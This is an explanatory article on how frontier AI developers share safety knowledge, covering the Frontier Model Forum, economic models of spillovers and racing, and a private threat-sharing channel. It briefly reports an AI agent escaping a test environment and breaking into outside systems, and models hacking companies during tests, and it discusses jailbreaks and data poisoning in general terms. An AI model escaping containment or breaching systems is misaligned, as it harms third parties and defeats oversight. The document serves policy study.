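# Shared safety research and best practices among frontier AI developers

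## What frontier AI developers share, and through which bodies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power, and they keep many of their methods secret. They also share some of what they learn about safety, including weaknesses in their models, ways of testing for dangerous abilities, and safeguards against misuse. Most of this exchange is voluntary, and much of it runs through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that the companies fund.

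"Frontier" has no fixed meaning. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls it a moving label, which lawmakers have tried to define by the amount of computation used to train a model. EU law sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), while California and New York set it ten times higher, at 10^26. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) uses performance instead. In *Our mission*, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company can therefore qualify without having the world's best model. The FMF deliberately made the definition broad to include more companies that could contribute to its work.

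### Why one company's safety knowledge is useful to another

Frontier developers build their models in broadly similar ways. They train large neural networks on huge amounts of text, then train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. As a result, their models tend to have similar weaknesses. If a researcher at one company finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards), the same prompt or a close variant has a fair chance of working on a rival's model.

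Two disclosures in July 2026 show how similar developers' safety problems can be. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI took responsibility for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, which had escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation. The agent had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. Although the causes differed, the people who run such tests at both companies need to know how to seal the environment and how to notice quickly when a model is acting outside it.

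Test methods and safeguards are also useful across companies. A set of exam questions on laboratory virology can test any company's model, whoever wrote the questions. A filter that catches requests for help with a pathogen does more good if rival companies use one too, because a person refused by one chatbot can try another.

### Four kinds of cooperation

The most urgent kind of sharing is the exchange of threat information. If one developer notices a group of accounts using a new jailbreak to get instructions for an attack on a power grid, it can pass the pattern to other developers, who then search their own logs for it and repair their own safeguards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have had a formal agreement for this since March 2025. Such information sharing differs from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority of a defined kind of event. The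 FMF's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes information sharing as continuing and reciprocal, and incident reporting as a one-way notice triggered by a specific event.

Developers also write shared guidance. In May 2025 the FMF published a brief on biosafety thresholds, which describes its members' emerging agreement on how capable a model must be in biology before its developer should assess it further or add stronger safeguards. Best-practice documents like this one explain how to carry out a safety task, but they are not binding.

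A third activity is funding research together. The AI Safety Fund pools money from the Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors, and the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) puts the fund at $12 million. One grantee, the biosecurity group SecureBio, built a 322-question test, with original photographs and micrographs, that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot practical work with viruses.

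Finally, developers can test each other's models, which is known as cross-lab evaluation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results. This is harder for a company than the other activities because it lets a competitor look for faults in its product and discuss them publicly.

Anyone can read a published brief, including a company that paid nothing towards it. Warnings about new jailbreaks, however, normally go only to participating developers, so it matters a good deal which developers belong to which body.

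### The White House commitments of July 2023

The US government asked for this kind of cooperation before the FMF existed. On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In one of them, the companies agreed to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about trust and safety risks, dangerous or unexpected capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards.

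In the text, each company also promised to establish or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices for frontier AI safety. The forum could also share information about advances in capability and emerging threats, and set up technical working groups. Separately, the companies committed to publishing reports, meant more for the public than for competitors, on what new models can do, where they fail, and which uses suit them.

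The companies promised only to "work towards" sharing information. The document specified no deadline, no minimum amount of information, no body to check whether the companies had shared any, and no penalty if they hadn't. A company could keep the promise by joining a forum and sharing little in it.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 26 July 2023, five days after the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the FMF's *Publications*. All six companies had signed the commitments. The seventh signatory, Inflection, never joined the FMF, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

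The FMF has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information with one another. These match the first three kinds of cooperation above. They do not include cross-lab evaluation, and OpenAI and Anthropic arranged theirs directly with each other.

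The FMF concentrates on severe risks to public safety and security, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It does not focus on the effects of chatbots on children or of automation on jobs. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems themselves, and frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy naming dangerous capabilities, the thresholds at which it will act, and the safeguards it will then apply. By the end of July 2026, the FMF had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports.

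The FMF is legally a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, though it states that it does no lobbying. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, still held that post in June 2026, when he submitted the *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. He answers to an operating board with one representative from each member company. Judging by the titles in the annual report, at least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy.

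In *Our purpose*, the launch text of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), the founders promised to give outsiders a voice by setting up an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds "over the coming months". A later description of the FMF's governance still referred to the board in the future tense, and the annual report of December 2025 lists only the company representatives. The FMF consults outside experts, for example in its biosafety working group, but they cannot vote on what it does.

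Members fund the FMF through fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and programmes accounted for between 55 and 61 per cent of spending. The AI Safety Fund is separate from this budget. The budget is small compared with what any of the six members spends on AI, and the FMF relies on members' specialists for much of its technical content. It can convene those specialists and publish what they agree on, but it would struggle to check independently whether a member was following the guidance, and none of its three mandates includes such checks.

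### Who is outside

The FMF named the same six members in May 2026, and its news list as of that September shows no new members since Amazon and Meta. Several large developers are therefore not members: xAI, which was founded by Elon Musk and makes the Grok models; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in China; and Mistral in France.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine developers, including all five of these, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute found no information on xAI or Mistral sharing with other companies. For the three Chinese developers, it listed only duties under Chinese law, such as reporting unlawful content to the authorities. The lack of public information is weak evidence that these companies share nothing with each other or with other developers, since private exchanges would leave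 little trace. Still, none of the five appears to have a public arrangement like the FMF's.

The four FMF members in the index (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) all scored higher than the five non-members. On a scale from 0 to 4.3, members scored between 1.32 and 2.66, and non-members between 0.33 and 0.88. The FMF should not be credited with this gap, mainly because it admits only companies that already have a safety record. The index also counts participation in information-sharing agreements in a company's favour, which gives members a small advantage.

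The entry conditions are fairly specific. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must show that:

- it can develop frontier models, or deploy them at scale;
- it has publicly acknowledged that such models pose risks to public safety and society, and has published guidelines for assessing and reducing them;
- it has review processes that may delay or suspend a model's deployment;
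- it supports safety research, including evaluations by third parties;
- it will take part in the FMF's work and help to fund it for at least three years.

Some outsiders would have to change their approach to meet these conditions. The Future of Life Institute urged Mistral and all three Chinese developers to publish a full safety framework, which none of them had done. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme AI risks are often "distraction tactics", a view that is hard to reconcile with a duty to acknowledge those risks in public. The conditions are sensible, because companies are unlikely to confide their weaknesses to a rival that does not take the risks seriously. But they also make the developers with the most to learn the most likely to be absent.

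xAI is a more mixed case. It has published a framework, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) refers to FMF best practices, such as protocols for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws). So the FMF's public guidance has reached at least one company that does not belong to it. The confidential channel is another matter. The FMF has so far piloted that among its members only, though in May 2026 it was working to bring in other frontier companies.

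### Other bodies

The FMF is the only one of these organisations limited to frontier developers, but several others do some of the same work. The Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016, brings companies together with universities, media organisations and advocacy groups to write guidance on responsible AI. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, maintains standard benchmarks, including one that measures how often chatbots give harmful answers. The Coalition for Secure AI, which Google and other technology companies launched in July 2024, produces open guidance and tools for protecting AI systems from attack.

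The newest body is the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched on 27 July 2026 with Microsoft, SpaceX, Hugging Face and others to build and share open safety tools. Lau and colleagues note that Nvidia cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that defenders need these tools. Microsoft is also a member of the FMF. SpaceX now owns xAI, which remains outside the FMF even though its parent company has joined the alliance.

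China's nearest counterpart is the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through it. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies are planning another body of their own to set standards.

### How to judge them

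Each of these arrangements can be treated as a governance mechanism, meant to change what companies do and judged by whether it does. Meetings, signatures and publications are then only a first step. For every form of cooperation between developers, it matters whether knowledge moves from one company to another, whether the company that receives it changes its conduct, and whether the risk to the public falls as a result.

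A developer that finds a jailbreak has shared knowledge once it describes the jailbreak to a rival in enough detail for the rival to reproduce it. The rival has changed its conduct if it then repairs its model, or delays a release until it can. Company records could contain evidence of either, though outsiders seldom see them. It is harder to establish whether risk has fallen, because that depends on what attackers do next. If they move to a model whose developer was never warned, the public may be hardly better off even though the two companies are safer.

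## Why competitors share safety knowledge, and why they hold it back

A developer that tells a rival about a safety problem gives away something it paid to find out. The rival may then spend less looking for problems itself, or use the time it saves to release its next model sooner. Economists worked out much of this for industrial research and computer security before frontier AI existed, and later authors adapted the ideas to AI. In most of their economic models, sharing saves companies money but makes the public safer only under certain conditions.

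### Research that benefits rivals

A spillover is the part of one company's research benefit that reaches other companies. D’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that sell the same product and do research to lower their production costs. Firm 1's cost per unit is

A − x₁ − βx₂

where A is the cost with no research, x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' amounts of research, and β is the spillover. β runs from 0, when a firm learns nothing from its rival's work, to 1, when it benefits as much as the rival does. Research costs γx²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The price of the product is a − bQ, where Q is the firms' total output.

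If each firm chooses its research separately, each does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If the firms choose research jointly but go on competing for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

The only change is that 1 + β has replaced 2 − β, so joint choice produces more research exactly when β is above 0.5. A firm's research helps its rival by lowering the rival's costs, and hurts it by making the firm a stronger competitor. When the spillover is large, the benefit to the rival outweighs the harm, and a firm that considers only its own profit does less research than the two firms would choose jointly. When the spillover is small, research mostly takes sales from the rival, so firms that choose together do less of it. In both cases, firms do less research than would be best for society, because customers get part of the benefit.

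Safety research on frontier models probably has a high β. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin note in their 1990 erratum that firms find it harder to keep generic, early-stage research to themselves than applied development. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Safety research consists mostly of ideas and algorithms, which spread easily, and its costs come up front, so companies probably do too little exploratory safety research. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a related problem, in which an AI provider that sells access to several competing businesses may underinvest in safety because it does not collect the full value it adds. The model covers ordinary errors, such as a travel agent's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

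### When shared work replaces a company's own

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, built a model closer to the exchange of threat information. Company 1 chooses its security spending, x₁, to minimise

P(x₁, θx₂) · L + x₁

where L is the loss from a breach, P is the probability of one, and θ is the portion of the other company's security work that it shares. In the simplest version P depends only on the sum x₁ + θx₂, so a dollar of the other company's work does the same job as a dollar of one's own. Each company then cuts its spending until it has exactly the protection it would have bought alone. Sharing saves money and leaves security where it was.

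An example with invented numbers shows why. Two labs each choose an amount of safety effort, x, which costs 1 per unit. Each lab gains 3·ln(1 + X), where X is its own effort x plus whatever the other lab shares. The logarithm (ln) makes each further unit of safety worth less than the one before.

| Arrangement | Effort per lab (x) | Safety each lab gets (X) | Net gain per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 2 | 2 | 1.30 |
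| Full sharing, separate choices | 1 | 2 | 2.30 |
| Full sharing, joint choice | 2.5 | 5 | 2.88 |
| Best for the public | 8.5 | 17 | 0.17 |

A lab keeps adding effort until the gain from the next unit, 3/(1 + X), falls to its cost of 1, which happens at X = 2. With full sharing, the labs still stop at X = 2, but they reach it together, each contributing 1 unit if they split the work evenly.

When the labs choose effort jointly, they count the benefit to both of them, so they stop where 6/(1 + X) = 1, which gives X = 5. People outside the labs benefit too. If the total benefit, including the labs' share, is three times the labs' combined benefit, the best level overall is where 18/(1 + X) = 1, or X = 17. The labs would not choose this level by themselves, because each would net 0.17, less than it would without cooperating.

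Even X = 5 is hard to sustain. If one lab does its 2.5 units and shares them while the other does nothing, the idle lab nets 3·ln(3.5), or 3.76, compared with 2.88 if it had done its part. The lab that kept its promise nets 1.26, slightly less than if it had never cooperated. The idle lab is free-riding, which means spending less on safety because it can use others' work instead.

The result that sharing adds no safety depends on the shape of the costs and benefits. Suppose the benefit is linear, 2X, and effort costs x²/2. An extra unit of work is then worth 2 to a lab however much it has received from the other, so each lab does 2 units with or without sharing, and sharing raises X from 2 to 4. In an intermediate case, with the original logarithmic benefit and the new cost, sharing leads each lab to cut its effort from about 1.3 to 1, but X still rises from 1.3 to 2. The gain in safety depends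 on how far shared work adds to a lab's own work rather than replacing it.

Gordon and colleagues found that receiving shared security work could make a company more or less secure. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is P = 1/[(x₁ + 1)(θx₂ + 1)], where x₁ is the company's own spending and θx₂ is the value of the work it receives from its partner. If a breach would cost 100, a company on its own spends 9 and faces a 10 per cent chance of a breach. When it receives work worth 3, it cuts its spending to 4, yet the chance of a breach falls to 5 per cent. With a different formula for P, a company that received shared work cut its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rose slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 per cent. It was still better off because the saving was larger than the expected cost of the extra risk.

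A jailbreak report seems to replace some of a developer's own work, because the recipient no longer has to find that jailbreak itself. A shared test may add to that work, since a developer that learns its model is good at troubleshooting virology has a new reason to work on safeguards. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* describes a similar effect in ordinary research: when firms run joint and private projects side by side, sharing information helps both, and the two kinds of research reinforce each other.

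Gordon and colleagues also consider what happens when each company decides how much to share, instead of sharing a fixed amount. If company 1 shares more, company 2 spends less on security, and company 1 gets less back. In the only equilibrium, where neither company gains by changing its own choice, both share nothing. They cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of respondents said they notified their industry's information-sharing centre after a security incident, and about 48 per cent notified no one. One possible fix is to charge each member for the other members' actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy in return, but somebody would have to measure those losses.

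The bleak result depends on the assumption that a breach at one company does not affect the other's profits. That assumption is doubtful for frontier developers, since a bad enough accident at one could hurt them all.

### Trust between developers

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated AI safety as a collective action problem. Careful development takes time and money, customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on other people. If being first is valuable, each company gains by cutting back on safety, and all of them end up worse off than if none had done so.

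In their model a company cooperates when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is its estimate of the probability that the other company will cooperate. It gets a if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it takes advantage of the other's cooperation, and d if neither cooperates. Askell and colleagues draw five helpful conditions from this: high trust (p), a large gain from mutual cooperation (a), a small loss from cooperating alone (b), little to gain from cheating (c), and a bad outcome for everyone if cooperation fails (d).

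The two labs in the example have a = 2.88, b = 1.26, c = 3.76 and d = 1.30. Because c is larger than a, and d is larger than b, a lab will cheat even if it is certain that its partner will share, unless something lowers the payoff from cheating by more than 0.88. A fine could do that, and so could the prospect of the other lab refusing to share next year. Frontier developers deal with each other repeatedly, and Askell and colleagues point out that repeated dealings help for this reason. They also say that being first may be worth less than people assume, since a company that comes second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

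### When developers spend the safety gain on speed

Safety costs money in the models above, and in race models it also reduces a company's lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team doesn't mind losing to another, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

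If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the n teams chooses a safety level of s = µ/(en), where e is enmity, or full safety if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. Halving the enmity lowers this to zero for two teams and 60 per cent for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries and running joint projects to reduce enmity. This is a reason to cooperate even when the shared knowledge itself has modest value.

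Sharing can also reveal how far along a company is, which is dangerous in this model. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds once both know each other's capabilities. Later work is less pessimistic about revealing capabilities. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, summarise an earlier model in which doing so publicly reduces risk, except in highly competitive races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, likewise found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes winning much more likely.

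*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. In this model, hidden capabilities make restraint harder because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level only once. Frontier developers release models often and react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems the better guide to how hidden capabilities affect restraint.

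Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors of what happens when sharing makes safety easier for everyone to achieve. If every company learns of a safety breakthrough, an AI system with a given level of performance becomes safer. But each company can also build a more capable and riskier system than it would have dared to before, and competition pushes it to do so. This is risk compensation, as when drivers go faster because they are wearing seat belts, and in a race it can cancel the whole safety gain.

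A safety breakthrough reduces risk if further performance is already prohibitively expensive, because companies can't use the breakthrough to increase performance. A small breakthrough may therefore do more good among careless companies, which are already pushing performance as far as they can, than among moderately careful ones. Among careful companies, only a large breakthrough is sure to reduce risk.

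Jensen and colleagues studied what happens when computing power gets cheaper. In their model,

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β.

A and B are constants, α and β measure how well each kind of work scales with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. For identical companies, cheaper compute lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of compute cuts safety, measured as the odds of avoiding a disaster, by about 16 per cent. Shared safety knowledge raises A, so each unit of safety compute achieves more, without lowering the cost of performance. It is therefore more promising than making compute cheaper for everyone, though a company could still respond by moving compute from safety to performance.

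In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms risk disaster when capabilities run ahead of a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race if the danger is low and show restraint if it is high; in between, either can happen. Joint research would make restraint easier to sustain if it made the threshold rise faster, but it would make racing more attractive if it only made exceeding the threshold less dangerous.

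Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs. They get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months when they compete, and in 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research. Requiring every lab to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 54 per cent, while the common rule lowers it to 4 per cent. These figures are illustrative, and the 75 per cent is an assumption from a forecasting group's scenario. The difference between the two policies still matters, because current cooperation deals mainly with safety measures and leaves speed to each company. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their capability findings at once, since none could then get ahead. Companies have strong commercial reasons not to publish them,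 and Gan notes that foreign rivals would read the findings too.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) show that a leader can, in theory, sometimes strike a more limited bargain with a laggard by sharing technical discoveries in return for restraint. According to Jensen and colleagues, this works only when the two are not too close in capability, so it is a poor fit for developers that release comparable models within months of each other.

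### Reasons to withhold

The obvious reason to withhold safety knowledge is to protect trade secrets. Askell and colleagues observe that research ideas, datasets and code are hard to separate from a company's product plans. A developer can often describe an attack, or share a set of test questions, without revealing how it trained its model. Safety training methods are much harder to share, because the useful detail may be what the company wants to keep secret.

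Some safety work also makes models more capable, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls a capabilities externality. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that models that write out their reasoning perform better and are also easier to oversee. A developer that finds an improvement like this has a commercial reason to keep it secret, and can also argue, with some justification, that sharing it would speed up the race. *X-Risk Analysis* proposes that researchers report their work's effect on capability alongside its effect on safety. Companies could then identify work that improves safety but adds little capability, and share that first.

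Liability is a less visible reason to hold back. A warning to rivals creates a dated record that the sender knew about a problem, which could be used against it in a lawsuit, and the recipient can no longer plead ignorance. But a company's own test results usually contain the same facts, so silence towards rivals may protect it less than its lawyers hope. A prompt warning could also count as evidence of care. Companies also hold back for fear of breaking competition law.

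Gordon and colleagues also mention reputation, since a company may not want competitors to know about its failures. Confidential channels and anonymous reports reduce this risk. Serious failures may come out anyway, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in July 2026. But outsiders may never hear about a near miss, so a company that reports one voluntarily accepts embarrassment it could have avoided.

### Reasons to share

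One company's accident can harm the whole industry by turning customers and lawmakers against the technology, as US nuclear operators recognised after Three Mile Island. This is the best reply to Gordon and colleagues' zero-sharing result, but it holds only for some accidents. If a chatbot embarrasses its maker, customers may switch to a competitor, and a company that expects to gain from a rival's trouble has less reason to help prevent it. The argument is stronger for the severe risks that the FMF works on. Even for these, as Gan points out, each lab bears only part of the danger it creates by moving fast.

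Developers also have attackers in common. Fisher (2003) reported on a model by two Harvard researchers in which companies that share data about attacks become less attractive targets. The researchers expected many of the benefits to take time to appear. Companies still have a good reason to share even if attackers just move on to those that don't.

Fear of regulation is another reason to share safety knowledge. Askell and colleagues note that industries sometimes regulate themselves to head off government rules, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists costly regulatory action among the possible commercial motives for safety. But this motive tends to reward cooperation that lawmakers can see, such as a new forum or a published guide, and they can't easily see how many jailbreaks a forum's members exchange. The pressure also fades if legislation comes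 to look unlikely.

### What developers should be willing to share

If these accounts are right, developers will most readily share information that is useful to rivals, reveals little about their own training methods, and helps against a common opponent. Good candidates include attack patterns, lists of malicious accounts, test questions, general guidance, and basic research that no company wants to pay for alone. Developers will be slowest to share safety methods that also improve performance, details of near misses, and unfixed weaknesses specific to their own products.

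Companies will probably be even more reluctant to reveal their unreleased capabilities or commit to a slower pace, although the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh suggest that both strongly affect the risk of a race. And if an agreement lets each company set its own safety budget, companies will probably spend some of what they save by sharing on building their next AI models.

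## The channel for sharing threats and vulnerabilities

Since March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) have had a private channel for warning each other about attackers, dangerous abilities, and weaknesses in their models. The agreement behind it is voluntary, so a company that has signed it may still share nothing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, describes less formal sharing before the agreement. The FMF held briefings on material that members had published themselves, including several jailbreaks from Anthropic and OpenAI's threat intelligence reports, and helped the two companies alert researchers at other member companies. Over the same year, it worked with members' experts and lawyers to settle what competing members could tell each other in private.

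### What members may share, and how they may use it

Only FMF members can take part, and whatever they share must fit one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who the attackers may be, how they operate, and the technical traces they leave.
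- **Capabilities of concern** are model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or acting autonomously.

The FMF kept the scope narrow so that the specialists who work on these risks receive information they can use, without searching through everything else. The narrow scope probably also helps members comply with competition law, because it gives them no reason to discuss prices, customers or launch dates.

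Capabilities of concern are the most delicate category to share, because a company that tells its rivals its unreleased model has become good at hacking also tells them roughly how advanced that model is. The race models discussed earlier give conflicting results on whether revealing this makes a race more dangerous, but a company's commercial staff are unlikely to welcome the disclosure.

The agreement also limits what recipients can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses. A recipient may use a warning to detect threats, monitor for misuse, find flaws in its own systems, strengthen its safeguards, design safety tests, plan for incidents, carry out safety research, or write internal policies. It may also use the warning to train its models more safely, for instance by generating artificial examples that teach a model to handle requests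 it used to get wrong. It may not use the warning simply to build a more capable product.

This last limit is hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns that a rival's model has a certain ability can't forget it when planning the next training run. The FMF has said only in general terms that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. It has not published the text of the agreement or any penalties for misusing shared information. A cautious company may therefore readily share details of an attack but withhold anything that reveals how its own defences work.

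### From one company's discovery to another's fix

The FMF has not published its procedure, but the rules suggest a likely route. Suppose a tester at company A finds a jailbreak that gets A's newest model to help with a cyberattack, and company B's model has the same weakness.

1. **The tester reports the jailbreak inside company A.** It goes no further if a manager treats it as a routine bug, or if it never reaches the people who deal with the FMF.
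2. **Company A decides whether to share it.** A may wait until it has repaired its own model, or its lawyers may worry about creating a record of the flaw.
3. **Company A sends a description through the channel.** If the description leaves out too much, B won't be able to reproduce the jailbreak.
4. **The right team at company B receives it.** The FMF itself warns that information can miss the people who need it when nobody has clear responsibility for acting on it.
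5. **Company B tests its own models.** B may have more urgent problems, or may find that its model resists this version and not try any variants.
6. **Company B repairs its safeguards.** This can take a while, because a crude fix might also block legitimate security work. None of the published terms requires B to make a repair, or to tell A whether it did.

Since B can't fix everything at once, it needs a way to decide which warnings matter most. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) proposed one in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened it to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws.

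A common scale should make warnings easier to compare if different people give the same jailbreak similar scores. The FMF is still testing whether they do, and is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. The first version covers only cyber jailbreaks. Representatives of five members endorsed the scale in the announcement, which has no statement from Meta.

### Why the FMF separates sharing from reporting

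The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) distinguishes information sharing and incident reporting from incident response, which means containing an incident and recovering from it. The affected company's technical, legal and security teams usually lead the response, often within hours and with incomplete information. At a workshop of the US standards agency NIST in May 2026, the FMF said it was "not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

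The FMF also argued in its May brief that sharing should not trigger a duty to report. Sharing depends on trust, and companies will share less if any message to a rival could lead to a regulator's inquiry or a lawsuit. A company that has noticed something odd but harmless would then be better off keeping quiet. The FMF adds that very broad reporting rules can overwhelm regulators with trivial reports, and that short deadlines can force companies to explain an incident before they understand it. A brief first notice followed by a full report would solve much of the deadline problem.

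One objection is that this arrangement leaves the public and regulators uninformed. Six competitors could know for months about a serious weakness in several companies' models while the hospitals and government departments that use those models remained unaware of it. Regulators would also find it harder to judge whether new rules were needed, because the best evidence would be in a channel they couldn't see.

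The FMF can reasonably reply that keeping the two systems separate does not cancel any duty to report. A company legally required to report a break-in must do so whether or not it has also warned its rivals. There is also good reason to keep some warnings private, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

This reply is weaker for near misses, which may not meet the legal definition of an incident. The FMF wants precise definitions of reportable incidents, with input from the companies that would have to report them, and considers voluntary channels better suited to near misses and early warnings. If lawmakers followed this advice, a company could tell five competitors about a serious near miss without having to tell any public authority.

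The FMF could narrow this gap by publishing the number of warnings in each category and the typical time to a fix, without describing any attack. Its members have already taken a similar approach to biology. According to the FMF's annual report, a March 2025 brief sorts information from biosafety tests into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see, and what should stay private.

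### What the FMF says the channel has achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published on 16 February 2026, reported that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said these had supported members' efforts to make their models safer. The collections of jailbreaks sound especially useful, because a recipient can test its own model against a whole set instead of waiting for individual warnings.

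The FMF had also used the channel to develop material on dual-use prompts, including guidance on how models should answer them and datasets for testing the models. Dual-use prompts are questions that both a legitimate researcher and an attacker might ask. By May, the FMF was claiming "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Neither account says how many items were shared, which members sent them, or how quickly recipients responded, and neither gives an example of one company fixing a flaw because another had warned it. Both come from an organisation whose board consists of those same companies. The accounts are decent evidence that the companies shared information but weaker evidence that recipients changed what they did, and they don't show whether the public is safer.

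Some of this secrecy is understandable. Publishing the number of flaws each member reported would embarrass the one that reported the most, which might well be the most honest. Publishing only combined figures for all six would avoid this problem.

Expansion has been slow. In February, the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, but its list of publications up to the end of July includes no announcement that an outside company had joined.

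### Use against distillation

The most specific public report of how companies use the channel is about adversarial distillation. Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and developers often do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It is adversarial when someone sends huge numbers of queries to another company's model, against its terms of service, and trains a competing model on the answers.

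Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect attempts to copy their models. Pooling information makes sense because a copier may spread its queries over many accounts and several providers, so each provider might see only a modest amount of odd traffic. A pattern that one provider spots can help the others search their own logs.

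There is a safety argument for this work. Meserole (2026) pointed out in his June testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape*, that distillation passes on a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the student model openly, anyone can use those abilities with little to stop them.

Developers also have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against distillation, because a successful copy of a model takes customers from the original. They would have this reason even if they cared nothing about misuse, so distillation is a poor test of whether rivals will share information when safety is the only benefit.

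Sharing also can't stop distillation attacks by itself. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that industry defences are necessary but insufficient, and that governments should step in. It also argues that large-scale distillation still takes a lot of computing power, so export controls on chips can limit it.

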